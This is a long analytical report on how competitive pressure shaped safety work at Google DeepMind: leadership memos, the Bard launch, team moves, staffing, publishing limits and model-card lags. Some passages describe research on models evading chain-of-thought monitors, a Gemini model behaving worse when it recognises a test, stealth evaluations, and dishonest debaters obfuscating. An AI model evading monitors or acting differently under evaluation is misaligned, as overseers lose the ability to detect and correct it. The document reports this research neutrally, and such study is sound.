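The remark suggests that the "final race" in the February memo was more than a phrase Brin used once to motivate staff. But it was made at a promotional event, to an audience Google wanted to impress. It is strong evidence of ambition, but it contains no instruction to anyone at the laboratory and no deadline.

### Brin's messages in spring 2026

In April 2026 Brin sent Google DeepMind's staff another memo, this time about coding. People often confuse it with his February 2025 memo, in which he wrote about the 60-hour week, office days and nanny products, because he used the phrase "final race" in the first and "final sprint" in the second. *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025) covered the earlier memo for Fortune, and a version of the article dated August makes that memo look six months more recent than it is.

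The Information obtained Brin's 2026 memo, and most other outlets relied on its report. TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap* quotes Brin as writing that, to win the final sprint, "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself, such as writing a whole program. *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents for complex ...". Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026) words the sentence about the gap slightly differently, perhaps because of translation. Without the full text, no argument should depend on Brin's exact wording.

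The gap was with Anthropic. Google's chief financial officer had said in February that AI tools wrote about half of the company's code. A month earlier, the head of Anthropic's coding product had said the share at his company was almost 100%. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies may not count code in the same way, but the figures suggest why Brin was worried.

Google had also formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to improve its coding models. Its leader was Sebastian Borgeaud, who had led pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, for Gemini, according to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*. Brin and Kavukcuoglu took part personally. Google tracked how much employees used the internal coding tools and ranked usage on a leaderboard. According to Wallstreetcn, a spokesperson told The Information that employees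 had widely adopted the tools and that this was greatly speeding up the development of Google's models.

In 2025 Brin had "recommended" office days and presented the 60-hour week as his own experience. His tone was harder in 2026, when he wrote of forcing engineers to use a tool. There is also far better evidence of action in 2026, because Google had a team with a named leader and a way of measuring use. The Information later reported that Google was reorganising the team, which had begun as a short-term group, into a more formal structure and widening its work to tasks such as making presentations. This suggests that a leader's push at Google can coincide with quick changes in what people work on, which makes it harder to dismiss the 2025 memo as mere talk. It doesn't prove that anyone acted on the complaint about filters.

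The coding push raises a different safety problem from "nanny products". The strike team's first priority was to make Gemini better at working with Google's own code, and Google can't sell a model trained on that code to the public without exposing trade secrets. Filters that protect the public do little for a model used only inside Google. Outside researchers can't test it either, and Google may never publish a safety document about it. Yet an agent of this kind can change the software Google uses to build its next models, and if it pursued goals its developers didn't intend, the damage would begin inside the company. The press reports describe no precautions against this, but they are about a contest over coding, so the omission is weaker evidence than an omission from a memo that anyone can read in full.

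In the later memo, Brin's end goal was still AI that improves itself, according to The Information's report as quoted by TechRadar. He had put the same goal first in his February 2025 memo, 14 months earlier.

Brin's call for more speed at the April town hall became public only on 12 August, when Reuters reported it, citing one anonymous person. Two people said that in recent months he had urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. He still had no executive title. Google declined to answer questions about his recent involvement and did not make him available for an interview.

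The timing of these messages fits the idea that Google's leaders put more pressure on staff when the company is behind. The code red followed ChatGPT, and the February 2025 memo came while Google was still catching up. The town hall coincided with the Mythos preview, only about two months after Google had regained first place, so any relief from that lead was brief. But leaks may also be more common when Google is behind, because worried employees talk to reporters more and editors are keener on stories about a big company in trouble.

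A source familiar with Brin's efforts told Reuters that he had used his implicit power as a co-founder to steer resources towards particular areas, including recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve without human intervention. Google's cloud division and DeepMind were already at odds over how to share the company's scarce AI chips. If the source is right, this probably left fewer resources for other work at DeepMind, though Reuters does not report which work.

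## Reorganisations and staff accounts of the pressure

In April 2023 Bloomberg published the fullest early account of this pressure from people who worked at Google. It covered the launch of Bard, the chatbot Google built to compete with ChatGPT, and drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents. Insurance Journal reprinted it in full as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

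### The Bard launch

Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before opening it to the public in March 2023. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February someone had posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal message group. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

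Bloomberg cites screenshots of the testers' discussion, so that part of its account doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But such trials are meant to find bad answers, and Bloomberg doesn't say how often Bard gave them or how ChatGPT did on the same questions. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

Jen Gennai led Google's responsible innovation group, which was in charge of upholding the company's AI principles. In March, members of her team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger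 guardrails and disclaimers.

These accounts differ over who made the decision, but Gennai did not dispute the reviewers' conclusions, and Google launched Bard shortly afterwards. The added guardrails may have met some of the reviewers' objections. Gennai's description of the group that made the decision includes nobody whose main job was safety, and she didn't say what finding would have stopped the launch.

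Google scores its products in several categories to judge whether they are ready for release. According to Bloomberg, Gennai told her group at a meeting in December 2022 that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety would still have to score 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said that a product might not need 99% and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough. This is the clearest case staff have described of competition lowering a safety standard at Google, because the head of the reviewing team proposed the lower score and gave speed as the reason.

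The Bard accounts also go against the prediction that a company in a hurry will protect the safety work its customers can see. Bias and wrong answers are among a chatbot's most visible failures. Employees explained this by saying that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a new product's faults as long as Google called it an "experiment". If so, the label made visible failures less damaging to Google and weakened the usual reason for preventing them. The accounts don't cover weapons tests or alignment research, so they can't show whether those fared better or worse.

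Staff responsible for safety and ethics said that Google had told them not to obstruct or try to kill the new AI tools, and some thought speaking up had become futile. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except at Google Cloud and in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it. In January, however, the responsible AI team had lost at least three members to layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes.

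Some of these problems began before ChatGPT. More than a dozen current and former employees traced a turning point to the winter of 2020–21, when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over research. A former employee said that managers had discouraged them from working on fairness so persistently that it affected their performance review. The reviewers who objected to Bard therefore belonged to a field that already had little standing at Google, and competition made them easier to override.

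### Accounts from the years of catching up

Accounts agree that the pace was fast. Victor reports in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* that managers told Bard's staff to work at "Bard speed", which staff understood to mean much faster. For a March 2025 account of the catch-up effort, WIRED interviewed more than 50 current and former employees, including Sissie Hsiao, the vice president who ran the chatbot. "It's been like sprinting a marathon," she said, in a passage that Quartz quotes. She said that Google had asked for "quality over speed, but fast", which leaves open what staff should do when they can't have both. She called the wrong answer in Bard's first advertisement "an innocent mistake".

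Hsiao had reason to describe her own product kindly, but her account of the workload matches that of Bloomberg's critics. They disagree about the downsides of the speed. The critics think it left too little time to study possible harms, while Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" coming out of the code red. One former employee said that before the code red, engineers could struggle to get access to Google's own best models.

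Outsiders also came to rely more on staff accounts as Google limited when it would publish research. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article, reported that Jeff Dean told Google's research division in February 2023 that it would share papers only after the work had become products. The article cited two people with knowledge of the meeting.

### Who controlled Gemini

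At the time of the 2023 merger, Google DeepMind built the models but did not run the chatbot. Google moved the Gemini app team into the laboratory in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind*. Hsiao now reported to Hassabis. Pichai expected quicker feedback and a better rollout of new models in the app, according to Digital Watch's *Google merges Gemini with DeepMind*. The move had an advantage for safety, because the people who trained the model would hear sooner about what went wrong for users, but also a drawback, because a laboratory known for long-term research now had a consumer product to ship.

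In June 2025 Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu a second job as Google's chief AI architect. *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a memo in which Pichai wrote that the company had to "shift into a new gear" and that he wanted Kavukcuoglu to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products". Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. He remained Hassabis's deputy at the laboratory but reported directly to Pichai in the new post.

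Reuters later interviewed seven people familiar with Gemini's development, and its report appears in Calcalist's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*. Four of the seven said some DeepMind leaders lost influence after the appointment, and one of those four said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Five said that by August 2026 Kavukcuoglu had been responsible for model development for more than a year. Two said Hassabis had stepped back from managing Gemini shortly after helping to launch it in 2023.

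Google made the arrangement official on 5 August 2026 in published messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, "Frontier AI research" and the teams for the Gemini app and developers, and wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Hassabis wrote that he would advise on models and research as chair, and that it was "critical that we collectively get the next steps right". Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a safety team. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quotes a memo from Kavukcuoglu, who wrote that the mission "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" would not change and that the laboratory had to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

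People close to events disagree about how much the announcement changed. Martin Peers of The Information thought it "doesn't mean much". Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Bloomberg that it confirmed what was already the case, according to 赵's Chinese summary, *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) also describes Google as "formalizing" a shift. But a newspaper report based on accounts from a dozen people, including current and former staff, described a fundamental reordering that put power in California. According to OODA Loop's summary of that report, *Google’s AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside*, Kavukcuoglu now leads Gemini's development from a desk beside Brin's.

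Both descriptions can be right, because one covers a single day in August and the other covers two years. If Kavukcuoglu had been running Gemini since at least the middle of 2025, he was already largely responsible for Google's safety practice during the winter when its leads were short, and there is little reason to expect a sudden change from August.

The formal change matters if the two men disagree. As chief executive, Hassabis could presumably have stopped a release he thought unsafe, but a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu now has the final say on major decisions at the laboratory. No published account describes Hassabis using his authority to hold back a Gemini model on safety grounds, so it is hard to say how much of a check Google has lost.

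Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis had resisted some efforts that could have earned Alphabet more money or improved its position in AI. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business or cared too much about long-term research. Even if the report is right, he may have had reasons other than safety, such as protecting a research programme or finding a product dull. His resistance would still have given the laboratory some independence from commercial deadlines, and Reuters' sources describe that independence shrinking. Three of them said that teams under some of the leaders who left in August had enjoyed unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google has not said what will happen to those teams.

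A Google spokesperson denied to Nolan that power was shifting to Mountain View and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and its research autonomy. Much of the leadership, including Hassabis, would stay in London. Google also told Axios that Dean's departure had nothing to do with Hassabis's new role, though it announced both on the same day. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that daily work would remain largely the same.

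### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late

Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still unreleased in August. By then Google had released three smaller Flash models and started training Gemini 4. Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all.

Two people told Reuters that Google delayed the model by two months because internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in coding and other areas. So in this case competition delayed the release. A company that expects reviewers to rank its model within hours has a reason to hold back a weak one, regardless of the safety test results. A long wait before a release is therefore poor evidence of caution. The delay does give safety testers more time, but there is no information in the sources on whether Google's testers used it.

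There are several explanations for the model's weakness. Two of Reuters' sources attributed the neglect of coding that Nolan's engineers described to a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders about how to use it. Some people at the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. Google acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve in coding and agentic work, and said its teams were focused on both. It declined to comment on the claims about computing power and internal disagreements.

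Four sources also told Reuters that Google's bureaucracy made it slower to release models than its rivals. This is the only explanation that could involve safety, because an engineer waiting to ship might count the privacy review, the legal review and the weapons test as bureaucracy, along with duplicate approvals and too many meetings. Reuters doesn't specify which steps caused the delay. If Kavukcuoglu set out to remove it, the effect on safety would depend on which steps he cut. Google had already tried to speed up its reviewers once, with the Green Lane in 2023.

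The long effort to catch up has also tired staff out. One engineer who spoke to Nolan had long been working 60 hours a week to keep up with the workload, and said that constant crunch time usually works badly and people burn out. Brin had praised 60-hour weeks in February 2025, but the engineer attributed the long hours to the feeling of being in a race. All four current and former employees who spoke to Nolan said that having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale. Google answered that AI is intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly said they were excited about their work. Exhausted people probably check things less well, but no one in these reports connects burnout to a particular safety failure.

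### Who talks to reporters, and why

Bloomberg cites 18 sources, WIRED more than 50, Reuters seven, Nolan four, and the report that OODA Loop summarises a dozen. These numbers can't simply be added, because a person willing to talk to one reporter is often willing to talk to another, and the three articles from August 2026 may share several sources. Most of the sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether a "person familiar with the matter" worked on safety, sold cloud services or had recently lost a dispute with Kavukcuoglu. In August 2026 many insiders stood to gain or lose from how the press told the story. London staff were losing influence, and Google Cloud's executives expected the new leadership to ease their dispute with DeepMind over chips.

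In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, to Anthropic. Nolan's sources said that rivals were offering a lot of money, people were frustrated at being behind, and some wanted shares in a company that was about to go public. These reasons don't suggest that Jumper left in protest, even though Anthropic presents itself as the careful laboratory. Google responded to the exits with large retention bonuses for some staff. One safety researcher, Alex Turner, did resign on principle, but his signed account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, gives Google's deal with the Pentagon as the reason, so his resignation is not evidence of rushed releases.

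Staff accounts are gloomier than the workplace because people who are happy with their work rarely call a journalist. Unhappy people may also keep quiet. A current employee who spoke to The Verge for *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation. In November 2026, Google researchers bound by non-disclosure agreements asked for the freedom to discuss AI risks in public, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Their earlier silence did not mean that they had nothing to report. A few dozen of the laboratory's thousands of employees have spoken, and it is hard to say whether more of the others are quiet because they are content or despite being unhappy.

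For these reasons, the most useful claims are those supported by a document or those whose basic facts Google accepts. Two examples are the launch of Bard against the reviewers' advice and the transfer of a safety team in September 2026.

### Where the safety teams went

Google has moved its reviewers and safety researchers several times since it launched Bard. WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that in January 2024 Gennai left her role and Google split up her group of about 30 people. Gabriel, the Google spokesperson, said 90% of the group moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, while the other 10% stayed where they were. No one appeared to have lost their job.

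That spring Google moved other responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* says they moved "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The laboratory had also formed an AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Anca Dragan, who came from the self-driving car company Waymo and kept a part-time role at the University of California, Berkeley. *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms* says the organisation included a new AGI safety team.

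In early September 2026 Google moved a large team the other way, transferring the laboratory's AI responsibility team of about 90 people to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the move after reviewing the internal email that announced it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Two people told Reuters that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu had said at the August staff meeting that several "nontechnical" teams would leave the laboratory. If this team was one of them, the label does not fit its work testing models for weapons risks.

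Members of the team feared that their research would become less independent. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to know what to test for. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports the worry that risks and cybersecurity threats in new models would be harder to spot. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

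Google has a reasonable case that the testers are more independent outside the laboratory. Inside it, they would have worked under Kavukcuoglu, who has to get Gemini out on time, and testers who report to someone else can give him bad news more freely. Banks separate their risk officers from their traders for the same reason, but they don't put the risk officers in the lobbying department. Global affairs has its own interest in the results, since it has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe.

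Google's own reasoning from 2024 supports the staff's worry about access. If responsible AI teams did better work close to where Google builds its models, a team that moves away should do worse, unless Google gives it access some other way. The teams of 2024 may not be the same people as the 90 who moved in 2026, but the argument applies to both. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons depends heavily on early access, because a tester who first sees the model a week before release can find a problem but has little time to get it fixed.

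The timing fits the theory that pressure weakens safety work, because Google was at its lowest rank in early September and the team it moved does testing that customers never see. But Google was also bringing the whole laboratory closer to the parent company that month, and might have moved this team along with the others whatever Google's rank. None of the reports mentions a cut in the team's staff or budget. No one has published evidence that its tests have become shorter, later or less thorough since the move, or that Kavukcuoglu's appointment has changed a safety decision.

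It is also unclear who now leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Dragan is the last person publicly named as head of the Safety and Alignment organisation, and Google neither confirmed her in the role nor named a replacement in its August 2026 announcements. Kavukcuoglu oversees the laboratory's frontier research, so Pichai's message implies that the alignment researchers who stayed there work under him, directly or through other managers. The staff who test whether Gemini helps with biological weapons now work for the division that lobbies governments for Google.

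## Staff, papers and computing power for safety research

The best public figures on safety staffing at Google DeepMind come from its AGI Safety and Alignment team, which Rohin Shah leads. The team is the laboratory's main group working on existential risk from AI, and it does alignment research and frontier risk evaluation. In August, the team wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how large the team was, a co-author replied that any figure between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted as a member.

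The two growth rates compound to about 90%, so the team nearly doubled in 20 months. If it had 40 people in August 2024, it had about 21 at the start of 2023, just after Google declared its code red.

The laboratory was growing too, but probably more slowly. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an estimate by Zeki Data, a British data company, that the laboratory's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year. At that rate it would have grown by about 49% over the same 20 months, and the safety team's share would have risen by more than a quarter. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI throughout that period, so the share should have fallen if competition takes resources from work that customers can't see.

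These figures are rough. Zeki works from public information, and its 27% is an average that may not hold for 2023 and 2024. Nolan doesn't explain how Zeki treated the 2023 merger, which brought Google Brain's researchers into the laboratory all at once. If they count as growth, the laboratory may have grown faster than its safety team that year. Adding about 20 people is also a small expense for a company of Google's size.

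| Group | Period | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment team | 2023 | grew 39% |
| AGI Safety and Alignment team | January to August 2024 | grew 37% |
| AGI Safety and Alignment team | August 2024 | 30 to 50 people |
| AI responsibility team, before it left the laboratory | August 2026 | about 90 people |
| All research and engineering staff | average, by Zeki's estimate | grew 27% a year |

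### Staffing since 2024

The team's next overview, Shah and Farquhar (2026), *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, gives no headcount or growth rate. Even a growth rate would not show whether the team's share of the laboratory's staff had risen or fallen, unless there were also a figure for the whole laboratory. Suppose the laboratory had 2,000 researchers and engineers in August 2024 (an invented round number) and the safety team had 30, or 1.5% of them. With 27% annual growth, the laboratory would have about 3,230 two years later. If the safety team had grown by a third, to 40, its share would have dropped to 1.2%. It would have needed 48 people to keep its original share.

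The evidence on hiring since then is patchy. In an interview on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah told Wiblin that his team was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI and had a couple of roles open. The difference may reflect the companies' overall growth rather than neglect of safety. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI, so a safety team that only kept pace with the rest of Google DeepMind would also be hiring far less than its rivals.

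Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place about two weeks before that interview. By July 2026 Google was behind again, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised multiple roles across all the team's areas. So the team seems to have been recruiting more widely when Google was behind than when it was ahead, the reverse of what the theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because companies usually set hiring budgets months ahead and an advertisement doesn't show how many people Google hired.

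The team has also taken on new ongoing responsibilities. In a footnote to another copy of the post, *The AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind is hiring* (2026), its leaders explain that this work leaves them less free to hire excellent people first and find projects for them afterwards. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Anca Dragan, who started as head of safety, now also co-leads Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Her new role lets her apply her knowledge of alignment research to the product, but it also makes her partly responsible for how well Gemini competes.

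A count of this team alone would miss much of the effort, because it excludes Gemini Safety, which trains the current models to behave safely, and the security engineers who help to monitor AI agents. Shah and Farquhar write that their own team did most of the frontier safety work in 2024, but that the work is now spread across a huge number of teams at Google. In September 2026, the 90 people of the AI responsibility team left the laboratory, which reduced Google DeepMind's safety headcount even if they all kept doing the same tests.

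### What the team produced

Shah's *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* (February 2025) listed six things he hoped the team would accomplish by December. He guessed it would manage four or five, at least in spirit.

The first was a roadmap, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which the team published in April 2025. It concentrates on two dangers: misuse, where a person uses a model to cause severe harm, and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. To prevent misuse, the paper proposes identifying dangerous capabilities early and restricting who can reach them. To address misalignment, it proposes that developers first try to train a model to have the right goals, using forms of oversight that still work when the model is more capable than its overseers. They would then monitor the model and limit its access, in case the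 training failed. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026 that the approach had hardly changed in outline.

Much of the team's published work since then concerns monitoring, particularly of the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Many researchers had dismissed this text because it often misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Shah's team replied that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text. They argued that on a hard task a model has to work through the steps in writing, so one planning something harmful and difficult would have to leave evidence of it. The team tested this argument and found that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the chain of thought. But people must also be able to understand the evidence, and a future model might reason in a form that nobody can read.

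This work is relevant to the coding agents that Brin pushed Google's engineers to use. Press reports of that push mentioned no precautions, but Shah and Farquhar write that the team has worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring systems into agents used inside the company. They say they are still improving the monitors' quality and coverage, and they don't state how many agents the monitors cover.

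The team also met Shah's aim of developing tests for stealth and for a model's awareness of its own situation. It helped put probes, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity, into Gemini's production systems. Shah had also hoped to show that debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge picks the winner, beats strong alternatives on a realistic task. By July 2026 most of the oversight group's effort was going into such experiments, but the group had published none of them.

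The team had published theoretical work on debate. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into so many hard ones that its opponent can't find the flaw. In the team's solution, the opponent gives a probability for each smaller claim, and the dishonest debater must identify a probability that is wrong, which its own obfuscation prevents it from doing.

Since 2024 the team has moved towards work it can build into Gemini. It used to avoid the product's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor guides to future risks. It now has a "deep alignment" group that works closely with the Gemini teams, and *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring for Applied Interpretability* announced another group that would use production models' internal workings to make them safer. Commercial pressure could explain this, since a company in a hurry will more readily pay for research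 that improves its product. Shah and Farquhar instead say that models now resemble the ones that may soon speed up AI research, so progress on aligning today's models should carry over. Their reason is plausible, and they still fund work on much more capable systems, but outsiders can't tell from the shift alone which explanation is right.

Shah compared how many AGI safety papers the companies produced in 2023 and 2024, which he called a "very dumb baseline". Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers and OpenAI fewer, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. Shah, who was recruiting for his team at the time, concluded that it was productive per person, but he acknowledged that the comparison left out quality and unpublished work. In the year before that post, his staff also supervised about 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.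 In the two years to July 2026, the team advised more than 70 outside pieces of work, or about 35 a year, though these may not all be papers.

### Limits on publishing

Papers became a worse measure of Google's research after ChatGPT, because the company began to hold some back. Under a 2023 rule, papers had to wait until the research had been turned into products. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* reports that Jeff Dean justified the rule by saying OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Publishing had become harder for people working on language models as soon as Google declared the code red, and one former researcher described repeated, intense reviews with senior staff.

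Some employees feared that Google could use the extra approvals to bury critical research. They had a precedent in the 2020 paper on the harms of language models that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-wrote. Brian Gabriel, the Google spokesperson, responded that the company had a comprehensive review process and still applied it to the AI technologies it launched, which did not address the concern about papers. Dean had announced the rule to Google's research division, which did not include DeepMind, before the merger.

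The Financial Times reported similar limits at Google DeepMind in April 2025. It cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals to publish and that some papers faced a six-month embargo. According to Nolan, the embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

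Whether this affected safety papers depends partly on which papers count as safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a claim that the laboratory held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A study in which Gemini does worse than a rival at mathematics has little to do with safety, but a study of how to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice is safety research that also embarrasses the chatbot's developer. The reports don't identify any safety paper that Google blocked.

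Shah's team has published some unflattering results. It reported that Gemini may behave worse when it recognises that it is being tested, apparently because it interprets the test as one of strategic skill. The team also reported that sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading a model's internal workings, mostly failed to help with practical tasks, after spending much of 2024 working on them. The rules therefore did not block all unflattering results, though outsiders can judge their effect only from the papers that were published.

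A few weeks before the Financial Times report, Shah wrote that Google's bureaucracy sometimes tried to block things "for silly reasons", but that his team escalated important matters and got the right decision. He thought the delays were significant but did little harm to productivity, because researchers could work on something else while they waited. Delays can still hurt the people who would have used the results. Google shipped four Flash models in 106 days in 2026, so a safety finding held back for six months might describe a model that Google had already replaced several times.

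Much of the team's work on safeguards is also unpublished, though not necessarily because of the embargo. A team member said in 2024 that this work mostly applies known techniques, which rarely leads to a paper.

### Chips, and room inside Gemini

Google was short of chips by 2026. DeepMind and Google Cloud were competing for them, and in July Pichai told analysts that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage, according to Calcalist. A source told Fortune (2026) that Google usually responds to something badly underperforming with a big reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". None of the reports on the competition for chips mentions the safety teams' share of them.

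The team's statements are reassuring but come from recruitment posts. In February 2025 Shah wrote that a lack of computing power was not holding up any current project and that he didn't expect this to change. He estimated that increasing the staff by a given percentage, if under 25%, would do about ten times as much good as increasing the computing budget by the same percentage. Farquhar and Shah wrote in July 2026, during the shortage, that the team had "substantial amounts of compute" and that the answers from 2025 mostly still held.

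This is believable for a team of a few dozen, whose experiments probably use very little computing power compared with training Gemini. But two of Reuters' sources said that even coding had been short of computing power, and Google's leaders came to see coding as decisive. The team's move into production work may also make it more dependent on the computing power that the Gemini teams control.

A tighter constraint may be the number of changes Google can make to Gemini at once. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google has to produce a single model that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, such as speed and command of many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. He said the laboratory therefore makes only a few of the many safety improvements it could make at a time. He didn't blame competition for this, and a company with no rivals would face the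 same engineering problem, but it could spend longer on each model and include more of the improvements.

Google doesn't publish the current size of its safety teams, their budget, their share of the laboratory's staff or computing power, or the number of safety papers it has delayed. Shah came closest to giving a spending figure when he wrote that he was unsure whether Google had spent more on his team than Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had spent on technical AGI safety. A monthly record of the safety teams' computing power would be the most useful of the missing figures, because Google can reassign chips far faster than it can hire researchers. The record could show whether safety research lost resources each time Google fell behind.

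## Gemini release dates compared with safety reports

Google's release dates and the dates of its safety documents are public, and it can change them far faster than it can hire researchers.

Google publishes two kinds of safety document. A model card is a short summary of a model's training, limits and safety results, while a safety report is longer and gives the methods and results of the safety evaluations. The lag is the number of days between when people outside Google could first use a model and when Google first published either document. People outside Google could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days later, on 16 April.

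### The lag since 2025

| Model | First outside access | General release | First model card | Full safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | May or June 2025 | 16 April 2025 | late June 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | — | November 2025 | — | 12 days at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | — | February 2026 | — | 9 days at most |
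| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 days |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | none by 5 November 2026 | — | 8 days at least |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | by 21 November 2026 | — | 9 days at most |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | — | — | — |

A dash marks a date that the sources don't give. If a card gives only a month, the longest possible lag runs from the release to the last day of that month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated November 2025, and the model came out on November 18, so the lag was at most 12 days. The same method gives a maximum of 9 days for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The maximum is also 9 days for Hydrogen, a faster model based on Carbon, because Fernandez's developer guide *Gemini 4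 Hydrogen* (2026) cites the card nine days after the release.

The Argon and Carbon entries rely on Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when the laboratory published or last updated each card. Google may have published a first Argon card before 13 October, which would make the true lag shorter. The list had no Carbon card when its newest entry was dated 5 November, eight days after outsiders first got access to the model.

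Every lag with a known upper limit is shorter than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google seems to have become faster at publishing. The improvement came between April and November 2025. If the lag depended on Google's rank, it should have grown again in the summer of 2026, when Google fell behind. But Google kept publishing cards for its smaller models that summer, including Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in August. It listed the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, when it ranked seventh among laboratories. Later that month, Google released a voice model, Gemini 3.8 Live, and updated the card for its audio models nine days afterwards.

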